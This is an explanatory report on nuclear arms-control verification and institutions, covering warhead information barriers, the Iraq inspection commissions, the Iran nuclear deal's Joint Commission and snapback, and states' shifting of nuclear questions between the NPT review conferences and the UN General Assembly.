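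By November 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. But the Bush administration had rejected the disarmament programme of the 2000 NPT review conference, which endorsed the initiative, and Putin's government was less enthusiastic than its predecessor. Attention had also shifted to a separate bilateral deal, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. The Americans who negotiated that deal told the IAEA about it only when it was nearly finished. In September 2002 the parties declared the initiative's work a success and ended it. Each state could then sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did.

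In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew (2021) thinks that calling the project a "feasibility study" made it too easy to drop. That seems right, because the governments could end it without breaking a promise. Money was a minor obstacle. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, though nobody had agreed who would pay.

### How to check a warhead without seeing it

An IAEA inspector who measures plutonium in a civil plant gets the full readings. The same readings from a warhead component would reveal the mass and composition of its plutonium, which are design secrets. Showing them to an international team could also break the NPT's ban on helping other states make a bomb.

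The Trilateral Initiative proposed an information barrier, a sealed measuring system that takes the sensitive readings and outputs only a yes or a no.

1. The host puts the component in a closed container, and the inspectors check its tag and seal. They never see what is inside.
2. The container goes into a shielded box with detectors. One records the energies of the gamma rays, and certain energies belong only to plutonium. This answers the first question, whether any plutonium is there.
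3. The computer in the box uses the same rays to compare two forms of the metal. Weapons-grade plutonium, for this purpose, has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
4. Other detectors count neutrons. Plutonium-240 splits by itself and releases neutrons in small bursts, so the rate of bursts gives its mass. If the box finds 240 grams of it, and step 3 showed that it makes up 6% of the metal, the container holds about 4 kilograms of plutonium.
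5. The computer compares the total with a minimum that the parties have agreed for that site. A green light means that the item passed, and a red one that it failed. The numbers stay in the box, which shuts down if anyone opens it.
6. The inspectors seal the container again, so that they can recognise it later without repeating the measurement.

Passing the tests for composition and mass does not prove that an object came from a warhead. Any piece of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass would pass, so a dishonest host could hand over spare metal and keep its warheads. This is a serious problem for a treaty that counts warheads, but it matters little for surplus material, because the metal is out of use either way.

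In 2014 the researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a stricter test. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would leave. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same level, so the inspectors see no pattern, while a fake leaves a visible one. But the inspectors still need one warhead known to be real for comparison, and the obvious source is a warhead from a missile picked at random on an active base. Inspectors have not had that kind of access since March 2020.

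A harder problem is deciding who builds the box. Inspectors may suspect that a box built by the host always shows green, and the host may suspect that one built by the IAEA contains a hidden recorder. Mayhew explains that the host would have examined the Agency's equipment by secret methods, and might have rejected it without giving a reason or even returning it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had done so. Russian and American laboratories continued without the Agency and in 2009 demonstrated a working prototype that satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA has never authenticated the prototype, which handles only plutonium. Highly enriched uranium is harder to measure because it gives off weaker radiation that shielding can hide.

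### Treaties with no inspectors yet

A ban on making more bomb material would be much easier to verify than disarmament, because the IAEA already inspects enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate a verifiable ban, but it has held only a few weeks of talks, in 1998. The Bush administration announced in 2004 that such a treaty could not be verified effectively, and President Obama reversed that position in 2009. Since then, Pakistan has used the conference's consensus rule to block the talks, because a ban that left existing stocks alone would preserve India's lead.

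Verification would pose challenges. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2008) lists naval reactor fuel among them, since some navies run submarines on uranium that could also be used in a bomb. But the treaty has stalled over whose stocks to count, before negotiators had seriously debated inspections.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states without such weapons negotiated at the UN, provides for a verifier but does not name one. Article 4 requires the parties to designate a "competent international authority or authorities" to negotiate and verify the elimination of a member's weapons programme (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). A nuclear-armed state could join first and then disarm within ten years, a limit the parties set in 2022. It would then have to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The treaty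 thus divides the work between a body still to be chosen, which would oversee the elimination of existing weapons, and the IAEA, which would check that nobody builds new ones.

The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. It had 75 parties, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, states there stressed the need to advance a verification mechanism. The results reported by the Associated Press in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* include a programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests and a call to keep weapons under human control, but not the choice of an authority to verify disarmament.

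Waiting makes some sense, because a body designed without any nuclear-armed state would have nothing to inspect and might not suit the first one that joined. But preparation would take a long time. According to a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, verifiers would need accurate estimates of all the fissile material each state had acquired for weapons, and the identification number and history of every weapon.

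The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has done some of this groundwork. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, set it up in 2014, and more than 25 countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons. Its members have divided the dismantling of a warhead into 14 steps and worked out what an inspector could check at each. In exercises at Jülich in Germany in 2019 and 2022, teams followed a mock warhead through the process. The partnership trains people who would otherwise have no chance to learn the subject, but it has no legal mandate, and Russia and China are not partners.

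### Missing technology or missing will?

The Trilateral Initiative's final report, which Shea quotes, found "no technical problem" that would keep the IAEA from inspecting plutonium released from weapons programmes. But the Initiative was judging its own work, and the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or when plutonium counts as beyond recovery. In the parallel talks on disposal, Russian experts thought that mixing plutonium into glass with radioactive waste would be too easy to undo, and the Americans disagreed. The later prototype still supports the report's main finding, and Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have resolved the open questions with more time.

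New START is stronger evidence that the main obstacle was a lack of political will. Its inspectors had working procedures and had used them hundreds of times, but inspections stopped because relations between the United States and Russia broke down. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, negotiators dropped even a direct call for a successor treaty from their draft, according to Geo News.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. Mayhew describes a trap in which governments see no reason to fund verification research while no agreement is in sight, and then have no method ready when an agreement becomes possible. The Trilateral Initiative took five years to come close to a contract, and by then the governments that wanted it had left office. The same may be happening again. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to funding cuts at the American offices that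 would carry out a new treaty. It proposes that states help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers, since they are unlikely to admit inspectors soon. That could support a limit on missiles, but it would not show how many warheads each missile carries.

Verification technology matters more the further disarmament goes. Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 warheads, so if either hid 1% of its stockpile, about 50 warheads, the balance between them would barely change. If both had promised to cut to 20, 50 hidden warheads would determine which country was stronger. Existing methods are probably good enough to verify the next round of cuts, but no method yet could confirm that a country had given up its last warheads.

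## Why were special bodies created for Iraq and Iran?

Unlike South Africa, Iraq and Iran did not open every site to inspectors, and governments decided that the IAEA's ordinary powers were not enough and made special arrangements for each country. The Security Council created two successive inspection commissions for Iraq. For Iran, seven governments and the European Union agreed a deal in 2015 with its own committee, deadlines and procedure for getting around the Security Council veto.

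### Iraq's two commissions

When the Gulf War ended in 1991, Iraq had chemical weapons, long-range missiles and, as inspectors later established, biological weapons. No permanent body could deal with any of these. Governments did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993, the 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and no treaty covered Iraq's missiles. In April 1991 the Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry it out. The Council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA, with the commission's help.

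In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA Action Team had powers that inspectors do not have under any safeguards agreement. They could enter any site without warning, remove documents and destroy banned items. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until it had satisfied the Security Council. UNSCOM could also use an American U-2 spy plane and intelligence from several governments. By the end of 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

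UNSCOM and the IAEA did not work together easily. Under the ceasefire resolution, UNSCOM chose which undeclared sites the IAEA's team would visit. Many UNSCOM inspectors were weapons specialists on loan from Western governments. They relied on surprise, and some thought the IAEA too trusting because it had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. IAEA officials were used to working with a state's consent, and Hans Blix, then the director general, disliked UNSCOM's more confrontational methods.

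UNSCOM's closeness to a few governments eventually ruined it. Its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and within weeks newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. A year later the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Blix, who had retired from the IAEA, ran it with staff who worked for the UN rather than for their own governments.

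Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002. By March 2003 the IAEA had told the Council that it saw no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, had asked for more months to finish its work. The United States and its allies invaded that month and later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. UNMOVIC's experts on biological weapons and missiles dispersed after the Council closed it in 2007, and neither subject has a permanent international inspectorate today.

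Iraq's commissions worked better than their reputation in 2003 suggested, but they are hard to copy. They depended on a military defeat, an oil embargo and a Security Council that was nearly united for a few years.

### What the Iran deal added

Iran had not lost a war, so its government had to agree to any new arrangement. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, so Iran could lawfully stockpile uranium close to bomb grade as long as it declared the material. From 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, and Iran refused despite sanctions. The IAEA could count the uranium and suppliers could refuse to sell equipment, but no existing body could trade limits on the programme for relief from sanctions.

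Iran made that trade in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its main enrichment plant, Natanz, for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enrich none at its underground Fordow plant, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.

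Uranium makes up about two thirds of that gas by weight, so 300 kilograms at 3.67% contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. That is less than a third of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Iran would have had to produce more material to build one, and inspectors were likely to see it doing so.

The IAEA carried out the inspections, with more tools than it has elsewhere. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors into Natanz daily if they asked. Instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals transmitted their status. The Agency could also track uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. Inspectors could count the tubes, which ordinary accounting leaves out, to judge whether Iran was making centrifuges for a plant they did not know about.

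Resolution 2231 gave the deal's sanctions terms the force of international law, but the nuclear limits remained what the deal called "voluntary measures". Under the resolution, the IAEA's director general was also to inform the Board and the Security Council in parallel, at any time, if he had reasonable grounds for concern, so a case no longer had to wait for the Board to vote.

### The Joint Commission and the purchasing channel

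The IAEA could not settle arguments about what the Iran deal meant, so the parties created a Joint Commission of eight participants, the seven governments and the EU. It had no staff. The EU's foreign policy chief coordinated it, and each participant paid its own costs. According to *Annex IV* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission met every quarter, or within a week if a participant asked. Its work was confidential, and it decided most questions by consensus.

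Some of these questions were specific. The Commission had to approve the redesign of the Arak reactor, which was meant to limit how much plutonium it made, and any work on new centrifuge types that went beyond computer models. Iran also needed the Commission's consent to use explosive systems suitable for a nuclear bomb, even for non-nuclear purposes. This gave the Commission a say over work that the IAEA's mandate may not cover.

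The Commission also reviewed Iran's nuclear purchases, through a working group of the seven governments. Any state that wanted to sell Iran an item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list, or dual-use goods for nuclear or other civilian purposes, had to send a proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to the working group. The exporter had to name the buyer, the purpose and the place of use, and provide a certificate signed by an Iranian authority.

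The working group had up to 30 working days to decide, and any one government could block the sale. Two members could then appeal to the full Commission, which also needed consensus. If the Commission recommended approval, the sale went ahead unless the Security Council voted to reject it within five working days. Including an appeal, the review could take about 50 working days. After a sale, the IAEA could visit the place where Iran used a trigger-list item, and the exporting state could check on dual-use goods.

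The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has never had such a procedure. Under the Iran arrangement, one body ruled on each sale, and exporters outside the NSG had to use it too. Iran, as the buyer, sat in the working group and could vote, which no customer can do in the NSG. However, the working group saw only the purchases that somebody submitted. Legal trade also shrank. The UN (2022) reported that the Security Council had approved no new proposals since 24 June of that year, probably because American sanctions had by then deterred most sellers.

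### The 24-day clock

If a state refuses a visit under the Additional Protocol, there is no deadline for settling the dispute. The Iran nuclear deal set a deadline for disputes over access to places that Iran had not declared.

| Days after the IAEA's written request | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | Iran admits inspectors, or agrees with the IAEA on another way to settle the matter | Iran and the IAEA |
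| 15 to 21 | If they fail to agree, the Joint Commission advises on what Iran must do | Consensus, or five of the eight participants |
| 22 to 24 | Iran carries out the Commission's advice | Iran |

The five-vote threshold mattered more than the number of days. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held exactly five votes, so Iran could vote on its own case but could not block a decision, even with the support of Russia and China.

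If Iran still refused on day 24, a participant could start the deal's general dispute procedure. The Commission had 15 days to consider the complaint, and foreign ministers then had another 15. A three-member advisory board could also give an opinion during the ministers' 15 days, and the Commission could take five more days to consider it. The complainant could then go to the Security Council, starting a 30-day countdown. Without extensions, the process could therefore take up to 24 + 15 + 15 + 5 + 30 = 89 days from the request to the return of sanctions.

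Critics of the deal said that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. That is doubtful for uranium. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and refitted the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium when they took samples. The critics' concern was more plausible for work with no nuclear material, such as computer modelling or tests of conventional explosives, because a team could remove the evidence in a few days. The 24 days also began only with a formal request for access. Before that, the IAEA had to explain its concerns and ask for clarification, and this stage had no deadline.

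As far as is publicly known, the IAEA never started the Commission's time-limited procedure for gaining access. In January 2020 it instead used the Additional Protocol to request visits to two places where it suspected that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work years earlier. Iran let inspectors in that August and September, after the Board passed a resolution. The Commission's procedure might have been no quicker by then, because the United States had left the deal and the remaining Western participants would have needed Russia's or China's vote.

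### Snapback

In 1946 Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto for nuclear offences. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal kept the veto, but its snapback clause let a permanent member use it to restore UN sanctions rather than block them.

Any government in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the lifting of sanctions, and if no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed for any reason, six earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the resolution. Russia and China could not prevent this, because another permanent member could veto any proposal to stop the process.

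The clause had three limitations. It could restore only sanctions that the Council had already agreed. It would lapse with most of the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Iran had also declared in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so using the clause was likely to end the obligations it was meant to enforce.

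### How the deal came apart

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. Until then the IAEA had found Iran within the nuclear limits, except on two occasions when Iran held slightly more heavy water than the 130 tonnes allowed. The deal had no withdrawal clause, and the United States did not use the dispute procedure first. European governments set up a company, INSTEX, to trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

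Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in stages. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram limit on its stockpile and the 3.67% limit on enrichment, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, and in June 2022 it took down 27 of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under the older safeguards agreement, so they knew how much uranium Iran had, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges it was making.

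The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. It did, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that a government could not leave the deal and keep its rights under it, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany had not left, so they could use snapback, and they had reason to do so before it expired in October 2025.

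The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. All inspection stopped. On 28 August the three European governments invoked the clause by notifying the Council. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspectors might return, but ten days later the resolution to continue sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed. According to the UN record of the meeting, the Russian delegate objected that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to invoke the clause. Sanctions returned on 28 September.

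Snapback avoided a veto, as its drafters had intended, but its practical effect is much less clear. Russia and China, two of the countries whose trade matters most to Iran, do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and the voting rule cannot make them enforce the sanctions.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombing had missed (IAEA 2025). On 20 November the Board asked him to report on the restored resolutions as well as on safeguards. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

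Inspectors have since been allowed only into the Bushehr power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September 2026. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). There is also an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the IAEA has never inspected, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

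*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, added that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Iran has a reasonable point about the bombed buildings, where inspectors could be in danger and their findings could help an attacker choose targets. It has a weaker case for not telling the IAEA how much uranium it has left. The IAEA called the attacks "unprecedented" but does not accept that they suspend Iran's legal duties, and Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small technical steps.

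### What lapsed and what stayed

| Function | Who held it under the deal | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for declared nuclear material | IAEA | Still the IAEA's legal task, but inspectors reach only Bushehr |
| Additional Protocol visits | IAEA | Iran stopped allowing them in February 2021 |
| Tracking ore concentrate and centrifuge parts | IAEA | Iran ended it in February 2021 |
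| Ruling on disputes over access | Joint Commission | Nobody holds it; the IAEA can only demand a special inspection |
| Reviewing nuclear sales to Iran | Joint Commission and Security Council | Ended with snapback; the restored resolutions ban most such sales |
| Reporting to the Security Council | IAEA | Continues, on the Board's request of November 2025 |

The IAEA's remaining work rests on a safeguards agreement that Iran concluded in 1974 and that lasts as long as Iran is a party to the NPT. The tasks that lapsed existed only under the deal. Resolution 2231 automatically ended the review of purchases when snapback restored the old sanctions. The Commission's other work had already faded because the participants stopped meeting after talks to revive the deal failed in 2022.

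### Are such bodies a good idea?

The best argument for the Iran deal is that no general rule could have included its terms. A treaty capping every country's centrifuges would have needed the consent of Brazil, Japan and others with enrichment plants, which had done nothing to justify a cap. The eight participants finished the deal about twenty months after their interim agreement of November 2013, whereas the IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to agree on the Additional Protocol. For more than three years from January 2016, Iran kept to limits that a decade of Security Council orders had failed to impose.

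A small membership also made decisions faster. Snapback took a month from notification to sanctions. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes how the Board, after its finding of June 2025, repeatedly put off reporting Iran until September 2026 to give it time to change course. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of the delay was deliberate diplomacy and the sanctions had returned in the meantime. Still, the Board's rules have no deadline that would have forced a decision.

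Opponents objected mainly to the expiry dates. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran could wait for the limits to lapse and then enrich as much as it liked. Supporters replied that a ten-year delay was worth having and that the Additional Protocol might outlast it. Nobody can settle this, because the United States left long before the main limits were due to end. The dates did cause a different problem, because the European governments had to use snapback by October 2025 or lose it, which left little time to find out whether the Cairo agreement would work.

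Dependence on a few governments was the more serious weakness. One president's decision removed most of what Iran had been promised, and the other participants could not replace it. If a large country left the IAEA, the Agency would lose money and influence, but its agreements with every other state would stand. But Iran's membership of the IAEA, a permanent body, has not kept inspectors in the country. Iran restricted them in 2021 in response to American sanctions and shut them out after the bombing of 2025 and 2026, and it is hard to think of an institutional design that would have prevented this.

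Iraq's case strengthened the general rules by leading to the Additional Protocol, but the negotiators of the Iran deal tried to prevent a similar effect. Under paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the deal sets no precedent for other states. That clause reassured countries that feared the same restrictions, and it let the United States deny that it had accepted a general right to enrich uranium. It also means the IAEA cannot cite the deal when it asks another government to let inspectors count centrifuge rotor tubes. These counts were probably the most useful addition to safeguards since the Additional Protocol.

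## What do states do when several forums can take up the same nuclear question?

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Eleven months later, Western governments wanted the NPT's review conference to express concern about that finding, but they could not get that language into the final draft. The Board decides by majority, while the review conference works by consensus and Iran has a seat there. Governments therefore have good reason to look for a body whose voting rule suits them. Three times they have taken a stalled nuclear negotiation to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto: on the test ban in 1996, on a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2016, and on a Middle East free of such weapons in 2018.

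### Shifting, shopping and building a rival

Forum shifting means moving a question from one institution to another in the hope of a better result. Political scientists usually call it regime shifting, and much of their work on it concerns patents and copyright. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) examines how governments use the overlapping bodies in that field. Developing countries that had lost out in the World Trade Organization (WTO) turned to others, such as the World Health Organization, which gave more weight to access to medicines. They then used what those bodies had said to argue for exceptions in the WTO.

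Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish forum-shopping from regime shifting. A government forum-shops when it picks the venue most likely to give it a single favourable decision, as when some governments invite the election monitors they expect to be most lenient. Regime shifting is an attempt to change the wider set of rules. Alter and Meunier also describe strategic inconsistency, in which states write a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another so that they can choose which to follow.

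States can also create a rival institution. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation, and one of their examples is the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal American-led arrangement begun in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons materials. In their account, a group of states first fails to change an institution from within. If the group has another forum to go to and the other members believe it would leave, they will usually give way to keep it. The group shifts to another forum or creates one if the others doubt it would leave, or if somebody with a veto refuses to give way.

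States sometimes move a question to a forum where they have more power. In the 1980s, rich countries wanted stronger patent rules, but developing countries wanted weaker ones, and each country had one vote in the World Intellectual Property Organization. The rich countries moved the subject into trade talks, where they could withhold access to their markets. In nuclear disarmament, states without nuclear weapons have moved from bodies where a few governments can block them to one where they have enough votes to win.

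### How many votes it takes to stop a text

| Forum | Rule for decisions of substance | Fewest votes that can stop a text | What an approved text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | Consensus of 65 states | 1 | Gives governments a treaty to sign |
| NPT review conference | Consensus, by custom | 1 | Records political promises |
| IAEA Board | Majority of those voting, on most matters | 18, if all 35 vote | Can send a case to the Security Council |
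| UN General Assembly | Majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions | 65 under the two-thirds rule, if all 193 vote | Makes a recommendation, or opens a treaty for signature |

The review conference's written rules allow two thirds of those voting to adopt a final document after a 48-hour delay for more bargaining. The parties have never held such a vote, probably because outvoted nuclear-weapon states would ignore the result.

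The General Assembly has a similar weakness. A treaty it adopts binds only the states that ratify it, so a majority can settle the wording of a treaty without making any state join.

### The test ban goes to New York

In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which the mandate for the talks described as the "sole multilateral disarmament negotiating forum". India wanted the nuclear powers to accept a timetable for disarmament, and it objected to the rule that the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it. In June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had hinted that India would let the text through if the drafters dropped that rule, but they kept it.

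According to the Acronym Institute's account of what followed, India refused to let the negotiating committee attach the text to its report. With Iran's support, it then blocked the conference from sending the report to New York even without the text. On 22 August Belgium asked the conference to circulate the text as a Belgian document, which needed nobody's agreement. The same day, Australia's ambassador in New York, Richard Butler, and 50 co-sponsors put forward a resolution asking the General Assembly to adopt the text.

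By 9 September the resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members at the time, so hostile amendments had little chance. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it the next day. Five states abstained and 19 were absent, several of them because they owed the UN too much money to vote. Over 50 states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature two weeks later.

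Australia left the text unchanged. By Alter and Meunier's definitions, its move was closer to forum-shopping than to regime shifting, because Australia wanted a single decision that India had blocked. The move worked because nearly all other states, including the five that had done almost all the nuclear testing, had already agreed on the treaty.

India, Pakistan and North Korea stayed out. Pakistan voted for the resolution but said it would not sign until its "regional situation" allowed. India had lost its veto over the text, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign and that the treaty would never enter into force while that requirement remained.

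### Four weeks every five years

The parties to the NPT hold review conferences that last about four weeks and follow preparatory sessions in earlier years. According to The Astana Times' *Third Time is the Charm* (2026), three main committees each take one of the treaty's pillars, which are disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The president then tries to combine their work into a final document, in which the parties usually assess the past five years and make promises for the next five. The conferences do not draft treaties, so these promises are political, and no court or inspectorate enforces them. The parties have agreed on a final document at four of their eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010.

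The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its parties would decide, by majority rather than consensus, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995, when the decision was due, the nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension. Canada collected more than 100 co-sponsors for this, when about 90 votes would have been enough.

A treaty extended against the wishes of a large minority would have been worth less, so the majority bargained. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, put together a package that the parties adopted without a vote:

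- The treaty would continue indefinitely.
- The parties would hold more thorough reviews, with preparatory meetings that dealt with substance as well as procedure.
- They would finish a test ban by 1996, start talks on a ban on making bomb material, and pursue "systematic and progressive" cuts in nuclear arsenals.
- A resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arab states had made this their price.

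Governments finished the test ban on time. But the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

The next two agreed documents added detail (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the parties promised to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan and asked the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution to convene a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012.

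That conference never met. Finland agreed to host it, and the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava spent about a year consulting the region's governments. In November 2012 the United States announced that the meeting would not take place, because those states had not agreed on terms. At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and other Arab states proposed that the Secretary-General call the meeting by March 2016, with or without an agreed agenda. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, blocked the final document over this. The American delegation blamed Egypt for setting unworkable conditions, and Arab delegations replied that the United States was protecting Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Both descriptions seem fair, because the conference would have achieved little without Israel but might never have met if it had waited for Israel.

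### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Frustration with the review conferences was growing before 2015. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and more than 100 governments attended. In December 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group in Geneva that was open to all UN members, and no state could block its decisions. The following August the group voted 68 to 22 to recommend negotiations on a ban.

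Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the move to the General Assembly, which voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to start talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The talks followed the Assembly's rules, so two thirds of the negotiators could adopt a text. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided. After about four weeks of meetings, the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

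The new treaty forbids its parties to have nuclear weapons, to threaten to use them, or to host another country's. It needed ratification by any 50 states. The fiftieth ratified in October 2020, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. If the sponsors had copied the test ban's list of states that had to ratify, any nuclear-armed government could have blocked the new treaty by not ratifying it.

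All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither they nor any NATO member has joined it. By Morse and Keohane's definitions, the treaty's sponsors both shifted the question to another forum and created a rival institution, because the treaty has its own meetings of parties and review conference.

### The Middle East zone

The Arab states also went to the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a vote, and proposed a resolution calling on Israel to join the NPT. It passed in 2009 by 49 votes to 45, but similar resolutions failed in 2010 and again from 2013 to 2015, after the United States had lobbied against them.

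In 2018 the Arab states, led by Egypt, took the zone to the General Assembly. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference in 2019 and every year after until the region had a treaty. The vote was 88 to 4, with the United States, Israel, Liberia and Micronesia against and 75 states abstaining. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the 88 votes in favor were 96% of those cast but only 46% of the UN's membership.

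The conference decides by consensus of the states in the region. Its sponsors had avoided an American veto by setting it up through a majority vote, but they then gave every state in the region, including Israel, a veto in the hope that Israel would attend. Israel, the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, has not attended, and neither has the United States. The Arab states and Iran have taken part since the first session in November 2019, with Britain, China, France and Russia observing. The participants have a regular place to discuss what a zone would require, but no treaty text.

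### The failures of 2022 and 2026

After 2018, review conferences no longer failed over the Middle East zone but over other disputes. In August 2022 Russia rejected the final draft because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied. The Russian delegate said other countries also had objections, but only Russia openly refused the text.

In May 2026 Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, president of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference, produced four drafts and put none to a decision. He told reporters that "no one blocked consensus", because he had seen there was none and had not submitted the text. He said several passages had caused difficulty. One stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), he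 called it "a very important reason" for the failure.

Diplomats told the association that the United States had insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and complained that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator" at the closing session. Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, blamed American and Israeli actions in an interview with the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026).

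Analysts disagree about how much weight to give the paragraph on Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) treats the conflict over Iran as the main cause of the failure to reach agreement, but adds that another dispute might have had the same effect. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks agreement seemed possible until the last hours. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that the focus on Iran hides how weak the draft already was.

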